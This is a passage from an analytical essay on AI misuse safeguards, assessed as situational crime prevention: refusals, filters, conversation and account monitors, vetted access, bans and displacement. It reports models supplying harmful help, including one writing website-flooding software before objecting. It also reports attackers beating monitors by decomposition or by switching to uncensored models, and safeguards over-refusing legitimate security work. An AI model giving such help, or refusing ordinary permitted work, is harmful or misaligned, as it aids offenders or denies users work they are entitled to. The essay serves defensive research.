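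By December, the AI Security Institute had a harder range, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs at 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. In early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues judged that Gemini 2.0 Flash couldn't give attackers breakthrough abilities, but that conclusion no longer holds for the best models.

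The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for this test, so the results show what the models can do, not what they would agree to do for a member of the public. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open collection of simulated networks published in June, includes some with active defences, such as decoys that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. The models tested there set off decoys and often failed to complete long attacks. But the study came out six months before the Astra results, so it can't show whether the newer models would make the same mistakes.

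## At which stages can a safeguard act?

The AI Security Institute's hacking test left out some of the obstacles that real offenders meet. Situational crime prevention, an approach that dates from a 1976 British Home Office report, is about where to put such obstacles. Its supporters try to change the setting of one particular type of crime and pay little attention to an offender's character or upbringing.

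In 2003, Cornish and Clarke listed 25 techniques in five groups, each with a different aim. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* gives everyday examples. A steering lock increases the effort of stealing a car. Neighbours who watch one another's houses increase the risk to a burglar. Unmarked bullion trucks reduce the expected reward of a robbery, because robbers can't tell which vehicle is worth stopping. An efficient queue reduces provocations by giving people less reason to lose their temper. A written rental agreement removes excuses, because the tenant can't claim not to know the rules.

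"Risk" here means the risk of getting caught. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 40* explains that offenders can do little about their punishment once caught, but can do a lot to avoid capture by being careful. Situational prevention therefore tries to make capture more likely instead of changing sentences. It often relies on what the College of Policing's *What is situational crime prevention?* calls "capable guardians", which include security guards, police officers, locks and other devices. In the treasurer fraud, the guardian could be an AI company, a mail service, a bank or the treasurer.

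Traffic cameras show how large the effect can be. After Philadelphia installed and publicised red-light cameras, violations at some of its most dangerous junctions fell by 96%. Violations at the worst junctions might have fallen anyway, but probably not by that much. The publicity probably mattered too, because a camera can't deter drivers who don't know about it.

### Matching AI safeguards to the five aims

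| Safeguard | Main aim | Information available | Stages it reaches | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | More effort | The request and the conversation so far | Any step where the offender asks for help | Refusal of honest work, especially in security |
| Filters | More effort | Text and files going in or out | The same steps | Wrongly blocked answers, delay |
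| Monitoring | More risk | A series of requests and answers | Several AI-assisted steps together | Less privacy, false suspicion |
| Identity checks and vetted access | More effort and risk | Evidence of who the user is | Before the AI-assisted steps | Paperwork, exclusion of people who can't prove their role |
| Bans | More effort | The account's record | Later steps and later crimes | Loss of an account by mistake |
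| Reports to police | More risk | Whatever the provider has detected | Usually after the AI-assisted steps | Investigation of innocent people |
| Marks in generated content | Less reward | Whether AI made the content | Delivery and the victim's decision | Distrust of honest AI-written material |

Nearly all of these safeguards add effort or risk for the offender. A provider can also remove excuses by publishing rules and warning users who break them, and can reduce provocations by training a model not to encourage an angry user's wish for revenge. But the provider has little control over the reward from a fraud, which depends mostly on victims and banks.

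Refusals make a difference. Mai and colleagues concluded from their fraud study that safeguards significantly affect how much useful help a model gives. But an attack success rate doesn't show how much effort safeguards add. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which outlines how a developer could argue that its safeguards are good enough, suggests a better measure. Testers try to get a set of harmful requests fulfilled, and the developer plots each tester's successes against the time spent. A safeguard that turns ten minutes' work into three days' might put off a fraudster with poor English, even if persistent testers beat it every time.

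Filters also have weaknesses. The commercial filters that Gressel and colleagues tried flagged none of their romance-scam conversations. Checking the finished answer can also slow the service for everyone. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that the provider must either hold back the text until the check is complete or send text it can't take back.

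### When attackers and defenders ask for the same thing

Suppose a company has fixed a publicly known flaw in its software. Its security staff may ask a model for a working demonstration of the attack to check that the fix works. An intruder looking for companies that haven't fixed the flaw would ask for the same demonstration.

Bayes' rule gives the value of a request as evidence:

odds of an offender after reading = odds before × P(request | offender) ÷ P(request | legitimate user)

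If offenders and legitimate users are equally likely to send a request, reading it doesn't change the odds that the sender is an offender, however skilled the reader. The sender's stated purpose doesn't help much either, because an offender can claim the same purpose as a legitimate user.

The stated purpose of a request nevertheless strongly affects whether models comply. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, asked three leading models to collect from cloud storage any files likely to contain passwords, then delete the records of the activity. All three refused when the request had one introduction and complied when it had another, although the requested actions were identical. Most of the researchers work for Irregular, an AI security company, and the UK AI Security Institute funded part of the work.

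One proposal is to ignore what users say about their intentions and rate each request on five properties: how much of a potential attack the answer would carry out, how much harm that attack could do, the level of expertise in the answer, how much the answer would help a defender, and how often legitimate users make similar requests.

These ratings can separate requests that security catalogues such as ATT&CK and the Cyber Kill Chain classify identically. In one example, two users ask how to make software start automatically, one on a Windows computer and the other on a Cisco network device. Under the new framework, the Windows request is low in risk and quite common among legitimate users, while the Cisco one is riskier, rarer and needs expert knowledge. A developer could reasonably answer the question about Windows and refuse the one about Cisco.

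The framework estimates what society gains and loses if everyone who makes a request gets an answer, instead of trying to identify who is asking. That estimate is incomplete, because Linder and colleagues add up the benefit to defenders over all users but assess the harm from a single response. They mention the frequency of illegitimate requests only as a possible extension. Developers need that number, since a request that comes from a thousand defenders and one criminal should be treated differently from one where the proportions are reversed. The obvious places to look for it are prompt logs and the records of banned accounts.

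The ratings also depend on judgement. The experts differed little on how much of an attack an answer would carry out, but the researchers call estimates of legitimate use "highly subjective". The strictest example policy in Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate benefit to defenders, and the paper acknowledges that this would probably block many useful requests. Applied literally, the policy would stop a user from converting photographs to another format, because the paper rates that task as having negligible defensive benefit.

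Almost any sensible policy of this kind would allow a polite payment reminder, because writing one needs no expertise and honest people constantly ask for them. Hacking presents a similar problem when a harmful task is split into parts, because each part can get a low rating. Irregular accepts this and calls safeguards on individual requests "necessary but not sufficient".

### Following a conversation or an account

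Weak clues from several requests can add up. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to a fraudster, and that an account makes ten requests, each of which a fraudster is twice as likely to make as another user. If the requests are independent, the odds that the account belongs to a fraudster rise by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, to about one to ten. No single request would justify a second look, but the ten together do. They don't justify an automatic ban, because about ten in every eleven such accounts would be innocent.

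However, requests from one account are rarely independent. A debt-collection agency writes payment reminders all day, so the provider learns almost nothing from one more. An unusual combination of requests would be more informative, such as looking up the officers of many clubs and then writing to each club's treasurer as if from its chairman.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 versions of a conversation monitor on about 6,200 artificial transcripts of AI agents at work, some of which involved decomposition. When the researchers let the monitors flag up to 10% of harmless conversations, most monitors caught between 78% and 96% of the harmful ones. That limit is generous, because a provider that interrupted one in ten harmless conversations would soon lose customers.

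The monitors were worse at timing their alarms than at detecting harm. Pramod and colleagues counted an alarm as well timed if it came after the agent's first harmful commitment but no later than the action that achieved the goal. The best monitor's alarms were well timed in only half of the harmful conversations that used decomposition, and most of the badly timed alarms came too early. Early alarms are a fault in a monitor that cuts conversations off, but they could be useful to a provider that only wants to look more closely at an account.

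A refused request for criminal help is also evidence about the person who made it, and a provider that tracks accounts would want to keep it. Pramod and colleagues treat flags on refused requests as false alarms because no harm followed. On most of the models they tried, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent had refused the harmful step at once.

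In other transcripts, the user was innocent, and the harmful instruction was hidden in something the agent read, such as an email. A monitor that judged the content of the whole conversation ranked a harmful transcript above a harmless one only 52% of the time, which is close to chance. When the researchers told it to judge the agent's actions instead, the figure rose to 98.5%. A single Gemma model wrote all the transcripts, so real conversations may well be harder to judge.

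Even a perfect conversation monitor would miss work that an offender spreads over several sessions. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) compared detectors on 336 scenarios. The detector that judged each session separately found only 44.6% of the attacks, though 96.2% of its alarms were correct. Another, which kept a list of what each user had obtained across all their sessions, found 75.0%, and its scores imply that about 95% of its alarms were correct. Alarms would be much less reliable in ordinary use, because attacks are far rarer in real traffic than in the balanced test set. Experts also have to describe the components of each attack in advance, so the detector would miss a crime that nobody had described.

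Isak and Dressman assumed that each offender uses one account, which would not hold for the man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29. Sun and colleagues show that watching past requests can't reliably stop decomposition if the provider can't link an offender's accounts, so the provider must also find ways to connect identities or make new ones harder to create.

A monitor can use only the records that the provider keeps. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that AI providers could apply while their models are in use, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days unless the law requires longer. Google's Vertex AI service keeps prompts for 90 days if its software flags suspicious activity. Some business customers are exempt from this logging. If a fraudster researched clubs in May and wrote to them in July, the research could be gone from a 30-day log by the time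 the messages were written.

### What an account-level test must contain

A single-prompt test needs a request, a reply and a judge, but to test whether a provider would notice an offender over time, a red team has to write whole account histories. These should include ordinary work, because the offenders in the logs and company reports also asked for repairs, translations and advertising. They should also run over several sessions, with gaps long enough to show what happens when old logs disappear.

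The test also needs innocent accounts that make the same requests. For the treasurer fraud, these could belong to a debt collector and a club secretary who chases payments. For hacking, one should belong to a hired security tester. Without them, a monitor could get a perfect score by flagging everyone who mentions an invoice or a software flaw.

Each criminal history needs a label for the point when the offender has enough to cause harm, so that the red team can tell whether an alarm came in time. Some offenders should have several accounts, and some accounts should be shared. The red team must also decide what the provider does after an alarm and let the offender respond, because a ban may end one project but only delay another.

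An evaluation should report both uplift and the chance of detection, because an offender who gets a little help and then loses the account is a much smaller problem than one who gets everything and goes unnoticed. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) measures both and tracks users across separate conversations. It found that decomposition could often get past a monitor that tracks users this way.

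### Checking users, banning them and reporting them

Identity checks supply information that the request lacks. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. In its example, the ordinary model refuses to produce a demonstration of a published flaw, but a vetted defender gets one. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive version, will try the attack on a live system, and its users face stricter verification and account controls.

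Vetting users is a sensible answer to the problem of identical requests, but the announcement gives no figures for misuse by vetted users. It also makes an approved account more valuable to a thief. OpenAI seems to recognise this, because it requires stronger protection against stolen logins. Defenders have to apply and wait, and an independent researcher with no employer to vouch for them may find approval harder to get than a large company.

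Providers also ban accounts in large numbers. Anthropic (2026) reports 11.4 million bans between January and June 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million in the previous half-year (Anthropic, 2026). The totals include bans for breaking any of its terms, such as the rules on where customers may live, so they aren't a count of offenders. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and about 11% succeeded, compared with 3% in the previous six months. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or become more willing to correct them. In either case, these figures don't measure how many crimes the bans prevented.

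A ban works better if the offender can't register again. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had banned the accounts of a scam operation in Poipet, Cambodia, and blocked new registrations. The operation ran romance frauds, fake investments and police impersonation scams. Blocking registrations makes offenders work harder to return than closing accounts one at a time does, though they may still move elsewhere.

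Of these safeguards, only reports to the authorities could lead to an arrest. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American organisation that passes them on to police. About 84% came from matching uploaded files with known images of child sexual abuse. That method works because the files are illegal whoever has them, whereas the legality of a payment reminder can depend on who sends it. Anthropic's transparency figures include no similar count for fraud, although it says it shared intelligence on the cases in its September report with authorities and other companies "where appropriate".

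Marks in generated content, such as a hidden signal in an image or a pattern in word choice, help only if somebody checks for them. They show that AI made the content but not whether it is false. An honest chairman may also have a chatbot write his emails, so a mark in an email would give the treasurer little reason for suspicion. A mark in a cloned voice would be more useful, because few chairmen have an honest reason to call their treasurer using a synthetic voice. The telephone company or the treasurer's phone would still have to detect the mark, and an offender could choose a tool that doesn't add one.

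### Where to interrupt the email fraud

Cisco Talos used its seven-step script to look for points where somebody could interrupt the fraud. It suggests planting invented organisations online to counter automated research. Nobody has an honest reason to send these organisations a payment request, so mail services could block the sender of any such request. Talos thinks an AI provider may also notice repeated research and the writing of deceptive messages, though it concedes these are hard to tell from normal business.

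Talos considers delivery the most effective stage for a safeguard, because a mail service can slow or block an account that behaves oddly or sends too much mail. The last stage is the victim's own checks, where a club can require a purchase order that someone has to verify, or wait before paying.

Talos gives no data for this ranking. Simple arithmetic also shows that a point isn't more effective just because it comes earlier. Let a, d, v and b be the shares of attempts that get past the AI provider, the mail service, the victim and the bank. If each share applies to whatever got past the previous barrier, the share of attempts that succeed is

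a × d × v × b

Halving the share at any one stage halves the total. Money is therefore best spent at the stage where lowering the share costs least and offenders don't find a way round the safeguard.

There is some evidence that a safeguard can act at the delivery stage. In Talos's own logs, Gmail limited the mail operator's messages. But he was sending bulk mail, and a mail service has much less to notice when a fraudster sends one carefully written email to each club, a few a day.

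In the known cases, payment checks look more effective than email blocking. They stopped the fraud at both the swimming club and Talos's sports club. In the Dutch records, 89% of reported CEO frauds failed even though the message had reached the company. But this comparison undercounts what mail services stop, because a treasurer never hears about an email that was blocked. Ranking the two would require a count of the attempts each one stopped, and only the mail services can supply the figures for blocked emails.

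Talos's ranking also leaves out the bank. The FBI froze 58% of the money at stake in the cases it took up in 2025, which suggests the omission is serious. The UK AI Security Institute thinks it unlikely that any single approach to criminal misuse will be enough, and the treasurer fraud supports this view.

### A rule for choosing the point

A step is a good place to intervene if the crime needs it, someone who is able to act can see it, the offender can't easily replace it, and it looks different from what legitimate users do. An intervention can be useless if the step badly fails even one of these conditions. For example, a bank that can see a fraudulent transfer but can't tell it from an honest payment will either let it through or inconvenience legitimate customers.

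The table applies the rule to the treasurer fraud. The entries are judgements based on the cases above, not measurements.

| Step | Necessary? | Visible to someone able to act? | Hard to replace? | Separable from legitimate use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the officers' names | Yes | Rarely | No | No |
| Writing the email with AI | No | Yes, to the AI provider | No | Rarely |
| Delivering the email | Usually | Yes, to mail services | Partly | When the volume or account is unusual |
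| Getting the treasurer to pay | Yes | Yes, to the club | Yes | Yes, by asking the chairman |
| Receiving the money | Yes | Yes, to banks | Fairly | Sometimes |

Of these stages, the club's decision to pay is the best place for a safeguard, and writing with AI is the worst. An AI company that wants to reduce this fraud may achieve more by telling banks and mail services about suspicious accounts than by training its chatbot to refuse to write payment reminders.

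The result is different when an AI agent carries out a whole break-in. The user in the Talos logs who broke into camera services left most of the work to an AI assistant. An attacker with limited skill might fail without the agent, and the company that runs it can see almost every step. But a hired tester's agent would do much the same things, a problem that vetted access is meant to solve. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI reserved the strongest hacking functions of its new model for a small group of testers. By this rule, the restriction is well placed as long as offenders can't get an equally capable model elsewhere.

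## Does blocking one step prevent the crime?

A blocked offender may go to another place (spatial displacement), wait for another time (temporal), pick another victim (target), change methods (tactical) or take up a different crime (offence). A fraudster whose chatbot refuses to write emails to club treasurers might switch to another company's chatbot or reuse an old email, which are both tactical displacement, or might start selling fake concert tickets, which is offence displacement. Sometimes the blocked offender gives up but somebody else takes the opportunity, as when a rival supplies an arrested drug dealer's customers.

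The opposite of displacement is a "diffusion of benefits", in which crime also falls among people or places that a scheme doesn't protect. Offenders may not know where the protection ends, or may decide that the remaining opportunities aren't worth the trouble. For example, a fraudster banned by one AI company might assume the others were watching too, and stop using chatbots.

### Does crime move round the corner?

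A common objection to situational crime prevention is that it only moves crime around. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, examined 102 evaluations of prevention schemes that included some evidence on whether this displacement occurs. Some evaluations checked for several forms of displacement, or for one form in several places, so there were more than 570 checks. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the results for each form.

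| Form | Checks | Displacement observed | Diffusion observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Tactical | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Temporal | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Guerette and Bowers conclude that displacement is the exception, and that when it happens it usually cancels only part of the reduction in crime. They base the second conclusion on the 13 studies that had enough data to compare the crime prevented in the protected area with any increase nearby.

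The 26% is the share of checks that found evidence of displacement, not the share of prevented crimes that moved elsewhere. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded for each check whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, so a small rise in crime nearby could count as much as a large one.

Displacement and diffusion were about equally common overall, but that also depends on the spatial checks. Without them, the evaluations found displacement in 28% of checks and diffusion in 17%. This matters for AI because an offender who switches models changes methods without having to move. Only 49 checks looked for a change of method, and most of those evaluations were poorly designed to detect one. Crime can still fall overall when offenders change methods. When gates closed off the alleys behind one group of houses, burglars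 gradually began to get in at the front more often, but burglary in the area still fell substantially.

Reviews agree that displacement is usually limited. Only three of the 33 studies in a 1993 review reported a substantial amount. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* covers 43 studies of larger areas, where offenders would have to travel further to escape a scheme, and finds that displacement was uncommon there too. Campbell Collaboration's *Hot spots policing is associated with reductions in crime* (2024) reviews 65 studies of extra police attention to the places with the most crime, and finds that nearby areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer.

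These reviews mostly concern crimes in physical places, though some of the schemes dealt with fraud. Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud by introducing new identification procedures, and researchers who checked a range of other likely crimes found no sign that offenders had moved to them. But displacement can also go unseen. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that offenders may switch to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud. If a burglar took up online fraud, the burglary figures would improve even though the burglar was still committing crimes.

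### From streets to software

Whether offenders move depends largely on how motivated they are, what other opportunities exist and how familiar those are. Burglars prefer streets they know, so displacement becomes less likely with distance. If one supermarket improves its security, a casual shoplifter won't cross town to steal from another. People who commit crimes for money are more likely to look for a substitute.

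A fraudster can easily switch from one chatbot to another, since both work in much the same way and the second may be free. Running an uncensored model at home is harder because it requires a suitable computer and some technical knowledge. If the findings about places carry over to software, displacement should be common between similar chatbots and rarer where the substitute is expensive or difficult to use.

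There is little direct evidence on this. NSCR's *Situational Cybercrime Prevention* (2021) described experimental research on whether situational measures deter online offenders as "still in its infancy". Most of that research concerned warning banners, which tell an intruder that a system is monitored or that access is illegal.

Online drug markets provide some of the best evidence. In *Crime displacement in digital drug markets*, Ladegaard studied sales after Dutch police arrested HollandOnline, a leading MDMA seller on the hidden market Agora, in December 2014. He had been selling about $11,800 worth a week. After his arrest, the combined weekly sales of 18 other established Dutch sellers rose by about $7,000, replacing roughly 59% of his sales. The group's total sales, including his, fell by 11%.

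The 59% figure is rough. One seller gained about $6,800 a week, almost as much as the whole net increase, and there is no way to know whether the arrest caused that gain. Ladegaard also estimated that total Dutch MDMA sales on Agora fell by about 2%, after allowing for Christmas and technical failures. The standard error is 10 percentage points, so the estimate is compatible with no fall, although Ladegaard calls the fall significant.

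Closing whole markets had a clearer but temporary effect. In November 2014, police in the United States and 16 European countries shut down several markets at once, and the number available fell from 19 to 12. The number took a little over six months to recover and had reached 25 by March 2016. Many sellers from the closed markets moved to others and continued to earn well. Ladegaard concludes that such operations are arguably ineffective in the long run.

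AI models are harder for offenders to replace than drug markets. Offenders can set up a new market, but according to Hughes and colleagues, practically nobody in the criminal underground could develop a leading language model. Offenders who are blocked from one model can therefore move only to another that somebody else has built and made available. Their opportunities for displacement depend heavily on which models other companies release and how well those companies protect them.

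### Two findings on AI safeguards

Researchers have reached apparently opposite conclusions about how well AI safeguards work. Hughes and colleagues, whose paper is critical of the AI industry, conclude from a study of criminal forums that safeguards make it meaningfully harder for beginners to use AI in cybercrime on a large scale. Cisco Talos concludes from attackers' prompt logs that safeguards "did not provide much protection".

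Most of the forum evidence is complaints that jailbreaks seldom lasted more than a week. Some members turned to models they could run on their own computers, where a jailbreak keeps working because the model is "frozen in time". But these models were slower, needed expensive equipment and gave worse results. DeepSeek was an easier alternative, since members reported that it refused less often than American models.

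Talos saw an attacker make the same kind of move with more success. The Spanish-speaking hacker whose AI agent was called Alex wanted to find flaws in small applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram. A mainstream model refused, and he spent a lot of time trying to change its answer before switching to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. In at least one case, his agent then copied an application's database, with records of more than 1,300 users.

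In another case, an attacker who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions used an AI model to write software for flooding websites with traffic. The model objected repeatedly, but only after it had supplied a basic working version. After that, the attacker had to argue with it to get anything fixed.

Both attackers lost time to refusals, the sort of difficulty Hughes and colleagues describe, but a safeguard can delay an offender by three days and still fail to stop the crime. Talos mostly examines whether the attacker eventually got the result, while Hughes and colleagues examine whether safeguards made it harder to get.

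The people in the two studies also differ. Many forum members were beginners or ran small money-making schemes, while Talos's attackers had projects under way, and some were experienced. Talos's logs probably understate the effect of safeguards, because anyone who gave up after one refusal would leave almost nothing to study. The forums may overstate that effect, since people whose requests always succeeded would have no reason to ask there for a jailbreak.

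How long an offender needs help may explain more of the difference. A jailbreak that lasts a week can't sustain an automated business, but it gives somebody plenty of time to produce one program or a few emails. The conclusion about forums concerns large-scale use, whereas several of Talos's attackers only needed to finish a particular job.

Timing probably explains less. Most of the forum threads date from before 2026, when members mainly discussed chatbots, while Talos collected its logs from coding tools and published them in August 2026. A coding tool can do much more than a chatbot after a single successful request. But when Hughes and colleagues extended their study to July 2026, members were still preoccupied with jailbreaks, which had become more elaborate as companies blocked the simpler ones.

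Even allowing for all this, the studies disagree about how well models without safeguards substitute for mainstream ones. Forum members found them slow and disappointing, but the hacker in the Talos study got better results from one than from the mainstream model that had refused him. He may have been more skilled than most forum members, or the models without safeguards may have improved, but one case isn't enough to tell which.

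It is also unclear how much safeguards contributed to the beginners' trouble. Both studies found that people with little skill got poor results from AI even when it cooperated. The novice in the Talos logs who didn't know where to look for security flaws also faced frequent demands for proof of permission. Counting complaints or reading successful attackers' logs can't separate the effects of low skill and safeguards, but researchers could do so by giving similar beginners the same task with protected and unprotected versions of one model.

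Axios reported that hackers of all skill levels in the Talos study mostly used closed models, which their developers run themselves and don't offer for download. But Talos looked for logs from tools such as Claude Code and Gemini, so closed models were bound to be common in its collection. The finding is therefore weak evidence that attackers prefer closed models, despite their refusals, to uncensored ones.

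### What illicit prices could show

Hughes and colleagues suggest another way to measure safeguards, which is to track over time the prices of services that get round them. In 2023, one forum seller offered to turn photographs of women into fake nude pictures, at $1 for one or $75 for 90. If any chatbot would produce such pictures on request, few people would pay a stranger for them. The researchers therefore see the trade as a sign that safeguards were keeping out at least some unskilled users.

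Buyers pay for these pictures, so there is some obstacle to making them, but the low prices in 2023 suggest that it may be small. Someone who can find a seller, is willing to trust them, and can get the picture for a dollar doesn't need to spend hours evading a safeguard. For that buyer, the safeguard adds little more than a dollar to the cost of the abuse.

Prices may fall because computing has become cheaper, more sellers have entered the market or demand has dropped, not because safeguards have weakened. Many advertisements are also fraudulent, so their prices aren't evidence of how well safeguards work. In 2026, forum members complained increasingly about people who sold access to Claude that didn't exist.

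Researchers could deal with some of these problems by comparing prices before and after a sudden change at one company. In early 2026, for example, the public could use the image generator Grok to make sexual images of real people without their consent. If safeguards had been keeping prices up, sellers of such images should have had to cut their prices soon afterwards. Researchers could use the price of an unrelated AI service to estimate how much of any fall was due to cheaper computing. Hughes and colleagues propose the measure but don't test it.

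A fall in the price of jailbreaks could also serve as a warning, whatever caused it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which Joshua Clymer and colleagues published in 2025, describes a hypothetical developer that buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever they become cheap enough for a novice to afford, so that it can fix the weakness.

### How switching changes the result

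A simple formula shows how much displacement can matter. Suppose that a safeguard blocks a share b of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded. A share s of the blocked offenders switch to another tool, which works e times as well as the first, so that e is 1 if the substitute is just as good and 0 if it is useless. Crime then falls by

b × (1 − s × e)

The numbers in this table are invented.

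| Situation | b | s | e | Fall in crime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most blocked offenders switch | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 25% |
| Few switch | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 74% |
| Most switch, but the safeguard blocks more | 0.99 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 28% |
| Most switch, but to a tool half as good | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 58% |

A red team that measured only b would report that the safeguard stops 90% of attempts in both of the first two situations, although it prevents almost three times as much crime in the second. In the first situation, improving the safeguard from 90% to 99% prevents hardly any more crime, because most of the extra people it blocks go elsewhere. Making the substitute half as good more than doubles the amount of crime the safeguard prevents. The company that runs the first model usually can't do that alone, but other developers could, by protecting their own models better.

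The substitute doesn't have to be an AI model. If a fraudster already has an old email that works reliably, s and e are both close to 1, so the safeguard prevents almost nothing. A safeguard can even increase crime if the substitute works better than the original. With b at 0.9, s at 0.95 and e at 1.2, crime would rise by about 13%. Talos's hacker may be an example, if the uncensored model suited him better from the start and he hadn't thought of using it.

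Nobody has measured s or e for AI misuse. The Dutch drug sales give a rough value of 0.59 for their product, but those customers were changing suppliers in a market built to make that easy. Cisco Talos describes offenders who switched to uncensored models but doesn't count those who gave up, so its cases can't be used to estimate what share switched. In the fraud test by Mai and colleagues, two uncensored models often produced ready-to-use material, which shows that substitutes exist but not how many offenders would adopt them.

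The formula also treats all offenders as equally harmful. Suppose only one in five blocked offenders switches, but these are the most determined and would have caused four-fifths of the harm. Crimes might then fall by 74% (the second row of the table), but harm by only 25% (the first row). Offenders skilled enough to run their own model could well be in this more harmful group.

An analysis that leaves out delay and evidence makes safeguards look less useful than they are. An offender who needs two weeks to find another tool commits no crimes with AI during that time, and delaying a gang that works all year by a month is useful even if every member eventually switches. A blocked attempt may also leave evidence that leads to a ban or an arrest. These effects could matter more than the refusal itself, particularly if the company behind the substitute also monitors its users.

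The number of attempts can rise or fall. Some people may never try because they have heard that the company reports users to the police. If they also avoided other models, this would be a diffusion of benefits. Others may respond to a less effective tool by making more attempts. If a fraudster's emails work half as well but cost almost nothing, he can send twice as many, though he will then need more bank accounts and a mail service will be more likely to notice him.

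### Measuring a safeguard in days

Clymer and colleagues try to estimate how much harm safeguards prevent by asking how long they delay an offender and how many offenders would persist for that long. Their example concerns a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends at least two weeks trying to cause harm on a large scale. Experts estimate the number of attempts each year (a), the average damage from a successful one (D), and the chance of success after t days of work, p(t). They also estimate f(t), which describes how many days offenders are willing to spend. The expected damage in a year is

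a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates this without its assistant, with the assistant but no safeguards, and with both. The difference between the first and last results is the uplift that remains despite the safeguards.

Timing the red team's attempts to get harmful requests answered shows how much delay the safeguards add. Banning testers whenever they were caught would slow down the test, so the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds the time it would take to get new accounts. A separate team estimates that time by trying to get past the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods the team can't use.

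As an invented example, suppose that an offender needs 60 answers and can get two a day from an unprotected assistant, so he finishes in 30 days. Safeguards that can all be beaten add half a day to each request, which makes 60 days. Without the assistant, he would need 100. If 40 out of 100 offenders would persist for 30 days, ten for 60 days and three for 100 days, then 40 would succeed with the unprotected assistant, ten with the protected one and three with none. The safeguards would therefore reduce the assistant's uplift from 37 extra successes to seven.

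The model deals with displacement less well. It assumes the number of attempts is fixed and that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards, but take longer. Suppose the safeguards in the invented example added two days to each request, for a total of 150 days, and only one offender would persist that long. The formulas would then give one success with the protected assistant and three with none, as if releasing the assistant prevented two crimes. In reality, offenders would stop trying to get past the safeguards and use the 100-day method. A more realistic version would let each offender take the fastest route available, including another company's AI model. Experts who forget about rival AI models when they imagine a world without the assistant will overstate both the harm it adds and the harm its safeguards prevent.

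Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false, but they think a developer can choose assumptions that make the result err on the side of caution. They call their work a "toy model" with very uncertain inputs. Most of these inputs come from expert judgement, and few experts can have much evidence on how many days someone planning a mass murder is willing to spend on the attempt.

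Their method has an advantage over a single test before release, because the red team keeps looking for weaknesses while the public uses the assistant. If the estimated risk is heading for an agreed limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. One month was enough in a simulation with example numbers, where a new jailbreak made all the safeguards useless overnight but the risk took three months to reach the limit because novices still had a lot of work to do.

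That conclusion depends on the crime being slow. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests, and they leave fast-moving crimes as an open problem. The treasurer fraud takes few requests and moves fast. A fraudster with a working jailbreak could have the email written in a minute and the club's money by the end of the day.

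## How can misuse be modelled when it has few precedents?

Criminal records, prompt logs and company reports cover only past misuse that somebody noticed. They are enough to model the treasurer fraud, which clubs have reported for years. But the worst misuse of AI may be a crime that hardly anyone has attempted, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A developer that tests only well-documented pathways could prepare carefully for romance scams and overlook such an attack.

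An empty record isn't much comfort either. If a type of attack happens once in T years on average, the chance that t years of records contain no case is

e^(−t/T)

If an attack happens twice a century on average, there is an 82% chance that ten years of records contain no cases of it. The records would be just as empty if the attack were impossible. Older records are even less useful if AI has since made the attack easier.

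Criminologists face this problem whenever something new appears. Paul Ekblom, who wants planners to think ahead, gives the example of a borough that introduces wheelie bins. Within weeks burglaries rise, because burglars climb on the bins to get over garden walls and store their loot inside. Planners couldn't have found this method in records of earlier burglaries, but they could have anticipated it by asking what a burglar might do with a bin.

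### What one company has seen so far

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes five biological cases, none of which was an attack. The people involved were working scientists, several on state-supported projects, and the company does not claim that they intended harm. They asked for help with grant applications, study plans, data analysis and progress reports. The research could have led to vaccines and medicines, or to more dangerous viruses and toxins.

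The amount of help Claude gave varied. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about a virus with pandemic potential. Safeguards blocked such work on the stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest. Anthropic judged their help to be mostly clerical. In another case, a stronger model drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The safeguards allowed this partly because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

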